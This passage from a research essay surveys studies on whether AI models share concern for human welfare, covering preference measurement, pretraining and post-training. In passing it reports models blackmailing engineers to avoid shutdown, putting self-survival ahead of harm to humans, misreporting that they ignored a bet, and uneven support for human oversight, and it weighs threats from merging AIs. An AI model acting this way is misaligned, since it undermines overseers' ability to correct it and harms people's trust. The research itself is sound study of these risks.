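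The models may agree simply because the options for some values tend to be better advice, in which case they could still care about people to very different degrees. The correlation also compares ten averages, so two models could pick benevolent options equally often and still disagree about many individual dilemmas.

The correlation between declared and enacted values was only 0.32 in the models and 0.41 in people, so a model that puts benevolence high on a questionnaire may not favour it in a dilemma. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compares implicit associations, self-reports and forced choices about altruism in 24 models, and likewise reports a gap between models' stated altruism and their behaviour.

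### How much of the answer comes from the question

These disagreements could come from the choice of models, the outcomes or the wording. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the format of the question. Eight models each gave their preferences about 15 outcomes in five formats, five times over. One format used wording from Mazeika and colleagues and asked the model to choose between two outcomes. In two others, the model could collect points while a penalty grew step by step, and its score was the level at which it stopped. One of these described the penalty in numbers and the other in words. The fourth format asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes, and the fifth asked the model to predict its own next choice.

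Hung then divided the variation in the scores among its sources. This analysis covers only five of the eight models because not all of them gave usable answers throughout.

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| A ranking of outcomes common to all models and formats | 17.9% |
| Changes that a format makes to every model's ranking alike | 29.7% |
| One model's own ranking, stable across formats | 2.7% |
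| One model's ranking in one format only | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeated answers | 31.1% |

The models differ only in the 2.7% that is stable and the 18.6% that changes with the format. The changing part is 87.6% of their sum, calculated before rounding. In simulated data with no format effect, the same calculation gave 28% on average and rarely more than 36.5%. So if a study using one format finds that model A cares more than model B about something, that is only weak evidence of how the two would compare in another format.

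The 87.6% applies to differences between models, so it isn't evidence that the models' preferences are unlike. The ranking they share has far more variance (17.9) than the stable rankings specific to each model (2.7). If we could average over infinitely many formats, two models' rankings would have a correlation of about 17.9/(17.9 + 2.7), or 0.87.

In a single format, though, much of the agreement comes from models reacting to the question in the same way. If we leave out random differences between repeated answers, the expected correlation is (17.9 + 29.7)/(17.9 + 29.7 + 2.7 + 18.6), or 0.69. The numerator is what the models have in common, and the format accounts for 29.7 of its 47.6 points, or about 62%. Some of the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found could also be a shared reaction to having to answer A or B, but Hung tested too few outcomes to show how much.

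The formats often gave different rankings. Averaged over all eight models, the direct choice and the prediction of that choice gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two step-by-step formats had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. But the direct choice had a correlation of 0.01 with the numerical step-by-step format and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung did not fully rule out that the negative correlation came from a mistake in the wording of the verbal format.

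### The item on which models reliably differ

Hung also calculated how dependably the five formats together could tell the models apart on each outcome. The measure is the variance between models divided by itself plus what the format and chance contribute. The outcome with the highest score was human oversight. The models' own variance was 0.154, the format effect was 0.047, which averages down over five formats, and the random variance was 0.223, which averages down over 25 answers. This gives

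0.154/(0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) = 0.894

A high score requires the models to differ. If all five had wanted human oversight equally strongly, in every format, the variance between them and the score would both have been zero. The study's most dependable measurement is therefore evidence against a shared preference on human oversight, the outcome that bears most directly on human control. This difference also matters for which AIs might merge, if Dai is right that an AI that lets humans alter it probably could not merge with one that does not.

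A score of zero is harder to interpret. Four outcomes scored zero, including the deletion of a model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and the loss of memory between conversations. The five models might have the same preference about these outcomes, or they might have no stable preference.

Hung ran this small study alone during a research sprint and collected the answers in 102 minutes, in one language. The main analysis left out Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes, a model built on Llama. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero whenever it had to name a usable exchange rate, while Hermes often exceeded the length limit for answers. Leaving these models out made the rest look more alike. The average rankings of the remaining five correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.95, but Claude's correlated with theirs at only 0.13 to 0.54. Missing answers may explain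 part of that gap. The study shows how unreliable such measurements can be, but none of its 15 outcomes concerned human welfare, so it doesn't show how unreliable they are for ε.

### Whether there is a stable coefficient to compare

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares models' preferences over 50 outcomes when the models work in different settings. The overall rankings stayed mostly the same, but the exchange rates, at which a model trades one outcome for another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47, according to Hung. This matters because ε is an exchange rate. However, our uncertainty about ε spans several powers of ten, so an estimate that shifts by a factor of 2.47 could still rule out most of that range.

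A more basic worry is that a model's choices might not fit any exchange rate. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a direct reply to Mazeika and colleagues. They took outcomes from the original list and wrote six variations of each, making ladders of seven steps from worst to best, and kept 100 ladders after checking them. Models then chose between each step and each of the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same alternative. The rate at which it chooses the ladder's outcome should therefore never fall as the steps improve.

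Across 16 versions of the models, this held for only 59.5% of the comparisons on average. The lowest score was 10.1%, for a base model, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 when it could reason before answering. When the models saw two steps together, they identified the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But they lacked a consistent way to weigh the steps against something else, which an estimate of ε requires. If a model switches back and forth as the benefit to people grows, it has several points of indifference, and each gives a different ε.

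The test is strict, since one small dip among seven steps counts as a failure. The choice rates usually did rise overall, and a rising curve explained 93% of their variation on average. The test can also be too lenient, because a model whose choices don't depend on the steps at all has a flat curve, which never falls and so passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, which may partly explain its high score.

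Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised these scores by 33, 20 and 17 percentage points respectively. If models reason at length before bargaining with one another, results obtained without reasoning may understate how coherent their preferences are.

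Answers about life and species were the most coherent, passing 68% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it. That is mildly encouraging for measuring concern for humans, but only four of the 100 ladders belonged to this category. Another 11 dealt with human well-being. Coherence also doesn't show that the models' preferences are alike, since two models could each have a perfectly consistent ε, one large and the other zero.

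### Choices that cost the model something

If a model's stated preferences guide its behaviour, it should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers fitted each model's utilities over policies and over saving lives from different religions, countries and animal species. These utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

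The models could do better work, and when told to try hard they won 76.8% of comparisons. The null result does not show that the models lack concern for people, because in many pairs both outcomes saved human lives and differed only in whose. A model that cared equally about everyone would work equally hard for both. But the models did no better work for highly ranked outcomes than when no outcome was stated, which is harder to reconcile with a strong concern for the people who would benefit. Work done for harmful outcomes was worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no stated outcome.

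Models sometimes do sacrifice accuracy for a good cause. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause if it was not. In a second version, a low estimate sent the money to the good cause. If the donation had no influence on a model, its estimates should be the same in both versions. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that helped the good cause, which made them less accurate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, under the threshold of 40 million, while writing that it was ignoring the bet.

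The GPT models shifted less than the Claude models, but Betley and colleagues warn against reading this as a difference in ε between developers. A model may shift less because it cares less about the cause or because it is better at keeping its values out of its estimates. The experiment measures only the product of how much a model cares and how much its values affect its estimates, so comparing ε would require measuring the second factor separately.

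Some of the widest differences between models appear when their interests conflict directly with people's. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) reports how often older models transgressed in a simulation where their own survival conflicted with avoiding harm to humans. The rate was 0.00 for Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B and 0.01 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but 0.35 for a DeepSeek R1 model and 0.48 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The lowest and highest of these rates belong to the two Gemini models, so sharing a developer was evidently not enough to make them behave alike.

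*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) describes a similar split in a simulated society with conflicting interests. Models such as o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first by default, though they became more altruistic when a message board exposed them to social norms. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models pursued the collective good even when it left them worse off. These simulations test how models, mostly older ones, behave in a role, and a different prompt could change the results. Even so, they are a reason not to infer a shared ε from the near-perfect agreement in Reddit dilemmas, where the models were giving advice and had nothing to lose.

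### What a careful assessor should run

A good test would vary the benefit to people and the burden on the model separately. Tedious work could serve as the burden, since Wang and colleagues found that models tend to choose the shorter version of a dull task, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, more often than the shorter version of a creative one. An assessor could have the model choose between a pleasant creative task and a list of conversions that someone needs, and lengthen the list until the model switches to the creative task. Repeating this with larger and smaller benefits to people would show whether the model accepts more tedious work when people benefit more. The model would have to complete whichever task it chose.

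The design of *Social Priors* (2026) could help distinguish care for people from a habit of working. The paper presents the same creative and tedious tasks in versions that differ only in who benefits: a user who needs the result, a third party who may use it, the model acting for its own interest, or nobody, because the result will never be read. A model that accepts more tedium for a user than for nobody may only be following its training to serve users. If it also accepts more tedium for a stranger who will never talk to it than for nobody, concern for people becomes a more plausible explanation.

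The same trade-off should appear in several different kinds of format. Asking a model to predict its choice adds almost nothing to asking it to choose, because the two formats correlate at 0.99. Adding formats helps more than adding repetitions. Hung projected that going from five repetitions to ten would raise the reliability of a model's whole profile from 0.35 to 0.38, while going from five formats to ten would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. A single well-chosen item can need far fewer, as the one on human oversight did.

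The assessor should then report the average ε and the differences between developers, for human welfare alone. If the differences are small, a clearly positive average would support a shared concern, while an average near zero would mean shared indifference. An overall correlation can't distinguish these cases. Neither can scores that an assessor has rescaled separately for each model, as Hung did to compare formats, because the rescaling removes any difference in how strongly the models care.

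The results should also include refusals. Leaving out models that decline to trade human lives for other goods could make the remaining models look more alike than the full set, and could make the average ε too high or too low. It would also help to test at least one current model from every major developer, though there are few such developers. Even with perfect measurements of ten independent models whose ε values follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

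Some of the trade-offs should be incidental to the task, like the donation in the question about giraffes, because models often recognise an ethics test and may have learned which answers score well.

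## What shared pretraining data contributes

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models rank outcomes more alike, and suspected that overlapping pretraining data was the cause. The same overlap could give models a shared concern for humans. Developers train models on much of the same human writing. People express concern for one another throughout that writing, and a model that learns to predict it might pick up the concern. If so, AIs from companies that never exchanged any data would all give weight to human welfare, and merging them would not dilute that weight.

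Models pretrained on the same data should converge to some extent. A base model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and training moves these probabilities closer to what the data contain. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) notes that models that fitted the same data perfectly would be identical. Real models don't fit their data perfectly, but they learn in similar ways. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined over 1,400 snapshots of models in training, covering three architectures, two training sets and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions depended first on how common each word is, and later on longer and longer strings of preceding words.

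This convergence is in predicting words, and a model can predict what people write without sharing their preferences. For example, a perfect model of human text would continue a torturer's diary as accurately as a nurse's.

### Knowledge, characters and preferences

Human text could teach a model what people value, enable it to play characters who hold those values, or give it a preference of its own for human welfare. Only the preference directly affects what a merger of AIs would aim for. An AI that knows what people want can use that knowledge to deceive them, and one that plays a kind character in conversation may drop it when bargaining with other AIs. Knowledge helps indirectly, because AIs that do care about humans need it to describe human welfare correctly to a successor. The ability to play a kind character helps if post-training can make the model behave like that character consistently.

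*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says the company expects Claude to draw on human concepts by default because its training data includes human text. However, a model that has learned the concept of kindness is not necessarily kind.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated knowledge from preference in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. A clerk can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work that year, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers used midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model reads more documents, chosen or written by developers for a purpose. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, read 190 million tokens (words or fragments of words)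 about clerks who follow the charter. The researchers then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest.

In new cases where following the charter conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced 164 of the decisions with ones that chose the cheapest crew against the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions were about equally accurate about the charter and about equally likely to claim that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

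Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's choice cost. Without the 164 replacements, the model kept following the charter as the extra cost rose, but with them it followed the charter less and less. The replacements had changed its willingness to pay, which ε measures, but not its stated values. Still, a charter for imaginary ships is a weak stand-in for concern about people, which appears throughout the pretraining text and may be harder to override. Most versions of the experiment also had only one training run.

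### Lasting differences between model families

In post-training, many developers retrain a language model to score answers as human raters would, then use its scores to train an assistant. This scoring model, called a reward model, could inherit the leanings of the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma.

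The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In an earlier study, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The model based on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

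The researchers measured such differences using word lists from psychology. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern achieving individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Across 27 wordings of the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For 27 questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as it should if the leanings are consistent. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

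Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. This agreement could come from human text, but it could also come from the preference data that developers used to train all ten models.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the underlying language models. They looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 of the words and found the same pattern, both in the post-trained versions and in the base models. They also calculated which reward would turn one model into the other. If Gemma gives an answer the probability p and Llama gives it q, the score is

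½(p + q)(log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. The second comes from the mathematics of reward training, where increasing a word's reward proportionally increases the logarithm of its probability. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2 for "Love", the score is 0.4 × (−1.10), or −0.44.

Across the roughly 85,500 tokens that the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes. The gap usually grew with model size, contrary to the general convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found. Some of this growth may only mean that larger models put more of their probability on a single answer.

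The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Gemma and Llama models, using identical settings and data. One dataset had about 77,000 preference pairs, each recording which of two answers was better. Over roughly the first third of training, the gap narrowed as the Gemma-based model moved towards agency words and the Llama-based one towards communion words. The gap then persisted. With another dataset, reducing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more.

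A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and even after 100,000 pairs, the gap between it and the other two had not closed. A striking gap between Llama and Gemma also remained in reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method that preserves more of the original model.

Pretraining can therefore have effects that survive a good deal of later training, as the hypothesis of a shared concern requires. But these effects make model families differ from one another. In the earlier breakdown of ε, they resemble Fₖ, the deviation specific to one family, more than C, the deviation that all families share and that comparisons between models can't reveal.

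The study has two further limits for anyone estimating ε. First, Christian and colleagues compared finished base models and did not vary the pretraining, so the difference could come from the text or from some other part of the process. Second, a leaning towards communion words is not a human-regarding term, because a model can call love the greatest thing and still be unwilling to give up anything for people.

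### Changing what models read about AI

Experiments that vary the training text give better evidence of cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on different text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction.

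The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding a shutdown. They had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these scenarios and kept the other 1,503 separate.

| What the base model had read | Misaligned choices, scenarios used for the documents | Misaligned choices, separate scenarios |
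|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Adding that text in only the last 1% of base training gave most of the benefit, with a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when it was added throughout.

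A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% may reflect indifference or confusion more than hostility. The models were small by current standards, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on math and code that leading developers now use.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason, but had no safety training that could hide the effect. On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On realistic tests in which the models acted as agents, their average scores were about the same.

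One of OpenAI's conversational tests looked for sustained concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs. The copy trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on text about good ones, and both did better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that training on examples of misbehaviour may make it easier for a model to detect, and so make good conduct easier to learn later.

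In *Model Spec Midtraining*, two models with the same fine-tuning came to hold different values because the documents they were trained on earlier had explained the desired behaviour differently. Anthropic reports that such documents improved results at every amount of fine-tuning tested, from 1,250 examples to 80,000. Companies that write their own documents can therefore make their models diverge before post-training begins, even if they all start from the same web text.

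A model's concern can also extend to beings that its training text doesn't describe. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers, though these contained far fewer relevant tokens. The first version also became more compassionate towards people, whom the documents did not cover. After 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training, however, its advantage was gone.

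These experiments suggest that earlier text matters most where later training agrees with it or doesn't cover the situation. The results on animal compassion fit this less well, because the later training had nothing to do with animals, though the original dose was small. No company can rehearse a real merger of powerful AIs during post-training, so expectations from pretraining could count for more in a merger than in ordinary use. All these studies added or removed selected documents, and none removed people's concern for one another from all the pretraining text, so they show that text can shape behavior but don't measure how much of ε comes from ordinary human writing.

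### Stories about AIs that turn on humans

If models learn how to behave from stories about people, they may also learn from stories in which machines betray their makers. Because companies train on many of the same stories, all their AIs could learn the same lesson.

In fictional tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Claude did this largely because a gap in its safety training left it to fall back on expectations from pretraining. On this account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would, probably because of science fiction. The paper also considered two other possible causes, flaws in Claude's training on good behaviour and a side effect of its other training.

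In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though they were not about blackmail. In a larger experiment, such stories and documents about Claude's constitution together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. These results are good evidence that expectations from pretraining affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction created the problem, since good stories could help wherever the bad expectations came from.

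After the same training, the beliefs that models reported as Claude's still differed from those they reported as their own, even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not fully attached to the Claude character. If so, training can produce a kind character before the model has adopted all of that character's values.

None of this amounts to a negative ε. An AI that blackmails an engineer to stay in operation isn't doing so because it wants people to be worse off. In the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the model also stood to gain something useful by misbehaving, such as resources or survival. Stories about rebellious machines therefore seem more likely to give AIs shared aims such as survival and power than a shared wish to hurt people. Such aims would still be bad for humans, because a merger doesn't increase the weight on human welfare relative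 to an aim that all the parties share.

The controlled experiments give some reason to think that hostile text has a limited effect. In the study by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about badly behaved AIs to the training data raised the rate of misaligned choices only slightly, and did not raise it on the separate scenarios. After post-training, the model trained on the extra documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. But ordinary web text already contains many stories about badly behaved AIs, and filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices in the base models by 14 to 18 percentage points.

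### How much text developers share

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the most obvious shared source. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), most language models build on it. It holds more than 300 billion pages and gains 3 to 5 billion a month, but it leaves out pages that require a login, which include much of social media. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi among the model families whose developers used parts of it.

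Two companies can start from the same archive and keep different pages, and public datasets give some idea of how much the results differ. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that 58% of the Tamil text in the C4 dataset also appears in the CulturaX dataset, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text appears in C4. So a single overlap figure can mislead when one dataset is much larger than the other.

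Overlap also varies widely between pairs of datasets. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) found that C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion. A developer can also do without the usual web text. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents a large collection of openly licensed text. It found less than 2% of pages in common between this collection and the 1,000 largest web domains in FineWeb, a popular dataset drawn from Common Crawl.

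The leading companies disclose much less. In the Open Future opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that all the major developers pretrain on more or less the same material, namely everything publicly available they can get. They predict that honest disclosures would list nearly identical web domains. European Union rules should make this easy to check, because the official template for describing training data asks large companies to list the top 10% of the domains they have scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

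The companies have not supplied those lists. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, reported that most providers mention well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none names the sites it crawled. The group found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL has since counted 80 summaries and 46 models that still lack one. It is plausible that the companies train on nearly the same data, but outsiders cannot yet measure the overlap.

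Two models could learn the same thing from different pages if nearly all human writing contains it, just as two people can learn English from different books. Michaelov and colleagues saw the same phases of learning in models with different training sets. Concern for people is probably widespread enough to be learned this way, so low overlap between training sets would not rule out a shared cause. Overlap matters more for rarer material, such as a particular story about an AI or an unusual theory of human welfare, which a company could miss or deliberately leave out.

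### Text that models wrote themselves

The shared data is also increasingly written by AI. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that AI wrote or helped write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025, up from none before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They found signs that this makes the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone.

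Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reached the same percentage by another method. Pew sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl collections made between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest collection, 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and these may not be typical of the web. Both studies rely on AI detectors, which make mistakes about individual pages.

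The share in a whole training set would be lower, because developers also use older pages, books and other sources. If 20% of a company's training text came from pages published after ChatGPT's release, and 35% of those pages involved AI, then pages involving AI would make up about 7% of the total. That is several times the 1% of synthetic documents that changed the models' choices in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, though those documents were all about how AIs behave.

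Pages written with AI probably make developers' training data more alike, because a few widely used models produce text that many different people would otherwise have written. New models then learn partly from the outputs of older ones, in a weak and unplanned form of distillation. If the older models write as though they care about people, every company's next model may learn to write that way. A cheerful tone with no concern behind it could spread just as easily, and so could a mistaken idea of what is good for people.

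This also makes the hypothesis harder to test. A new base model's training data may include millions of answers from post-trained assistants, so a similarity between two base models is no longer good evidence that human writing caused it. To isolate the effect of human text, an assessor could train several models on pages collected before ChatGPT's release, with a different selection of pages for each, and compare their values of ε after identical post-training.

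## What post-training and model reuse add

Each company post-trains its models differently, using its own examples of good answers, its own raters and its own choice of which behavior to reward. But every company wants an assistant that does what customers ask, stays polite and refuses to help build a bomb, so it isn't obvious whether post-training makes models more or less alike. Greater similarity would help humans in a merger only if concern for people became more widely shared among the models than their other aims.

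### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about care

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long statements of how they want their models to behave. The companies ask for much the same conduct but differ on whether the model itself should care about people.

Anthropic uses its constitution to train Claude and treats it as the final authority on Claude's character. The company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. It takes good values to mean being motivated by genuine care and ethics, and having the practical wisdom to act on them. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out most rules for itself and to act well where no rule applies.

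OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. An accountant could do all of this without caring what happens to the clients, so care in this sense doesn't require a preference for human welfare.

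OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only the instructions they thought good for society, the company would end up deciding what is moral for everyone. An earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), likewise describes the company rather than its models when it calls human safety and human rights paramount to OpenAI's mission.

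The October revision seems to keep this position. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions and quotes a new warning that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI removed or played down earlier guidance on kindness and loving humanity. OpenAI described the cuts as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

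If both companies' training worked as intended, Claude would have a human-regarding term, while OpenAI's models would have a strong disposition to serve people's intentions and perhaps no human-regarding term at all. The published statements are therefore a reason to expect the two companies' models to behave similarly, but a rather poor reason to expect similar values of ε. Training may also not work as intended. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude, and adds that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, which it wrote for general-access models. The AIs with the most power in a merger might not be general-access models.

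Chinese companies must also follow China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, which require services to uphold core socialist values and not to endanger people's physical or mental health. These shared rules help make Chinese models alike, but again they govern a model's output, not its preferences.

A published statement could also influence a rival's models. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution and the discussion of it will end up in the training data of future models, including those of other companies. This could have some effect, since documents about well-behaved AIs strongly changed the choices of Tice and colleagues' models. But another company's model might learn what Claude is like without taking the description as a guide to its own conduct.

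### Tuning narrows each model's answers

Zhang and colleagues, who placed models in a ten-dimensional space of values, also compared models before and after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of instructions and good responses. Each model's answers in many situations form a cloud in that space. In all three pairs they plotted (the base and tuned versions of Bloom-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), the tuned model's cloud was smaller and its centre had moved.

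Tuning shifted Qwen models almost straight towards the human average. It shifted earlier Llama models in a considerably different direction, though Llama 3.1 deviated less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's final values depend more on the data and objectives used in tuning than on its architecture.

The shrinking clouds show that a model answers more consistently from one situation to the next, not that different models are converging. Suppose two base models have centres one unit apart and clouds with a radius of 0.8, so many of their answers overlap. If tuning leaves the centres where they are and shrinks each radius to 0.2, the clouds no longer touch, and the models disagree more reliably than before.

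Heavy post-training doesn't make all models equally consistent, either. In the study's main table, the spread of answers ranges from 0.065 to 0.150 for six GPT models, but is 0.453 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have trained its models to respond more to circumstances. Their base versions are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether post-training narrowed the spread.

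These results suggest that models in the same family share deviations, which matters for estimating ρ, the correlation between AIs' values of ε. A company's tuning recipe shifts all the models trained with it in a similar way, but the shift differs between companies with different recipes.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Comparisons of finished models can't separate the effect of the tuning data from the effect of the method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied both. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans most often disagree, including 200 that divide people by party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. They set some of the questions aside, wrote 25 rewordings of each of the others, and built eleven training sets for each division. Across the sets, the share of answers from group 1 rose from 0% to 100% in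 steps of 10 percentage points, and the remaining answers came from group 2.

They then trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using three methods combined into five training paths. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate given answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model produce several answers and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. The five paths were supervised fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning followed by DPO or GRPO, and fine-tuning followed by both in either order. In this first experiment, every stage before the last used balanced data.

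The agreement score is the number of questions on which the model gives group 1's majority answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's. A score of 0.5 means the model gives the two groups' answers equally often. If 70% of the training answers came from group 1 and the model scores 0.85, it has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training. On held-out questions, the models also moved towards the majority in their data, but less, and they hardly moved further beyond a 70-30 split. The training path mattered more than the choice of base model or the type of group. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. The amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues changed the random seed, mixed in ordinary task data, or started from instruction-tuned models.

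Amplification can make two companies' models more alike than their data, or less alike. If 60% of one company's examples put people's safety ahead of finishing a task, and 80% of another's do, training that pushes both models towards 100% brings them closer together. If the shares are instead 45% and 55%, training pushes the models in opposite directions. Most companies' data probably lean the same way on basic matters of human welfare, because few raters prefer an answer that gets someone killed. The data could easily lean in different directions on how much freedom people should give up for safety.

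The agreement score measures which side a model takes, not how much it would give up for that side. The experiment therefore gives evidence about the sign of a preference but little about the size of ε.

### How much later training removes

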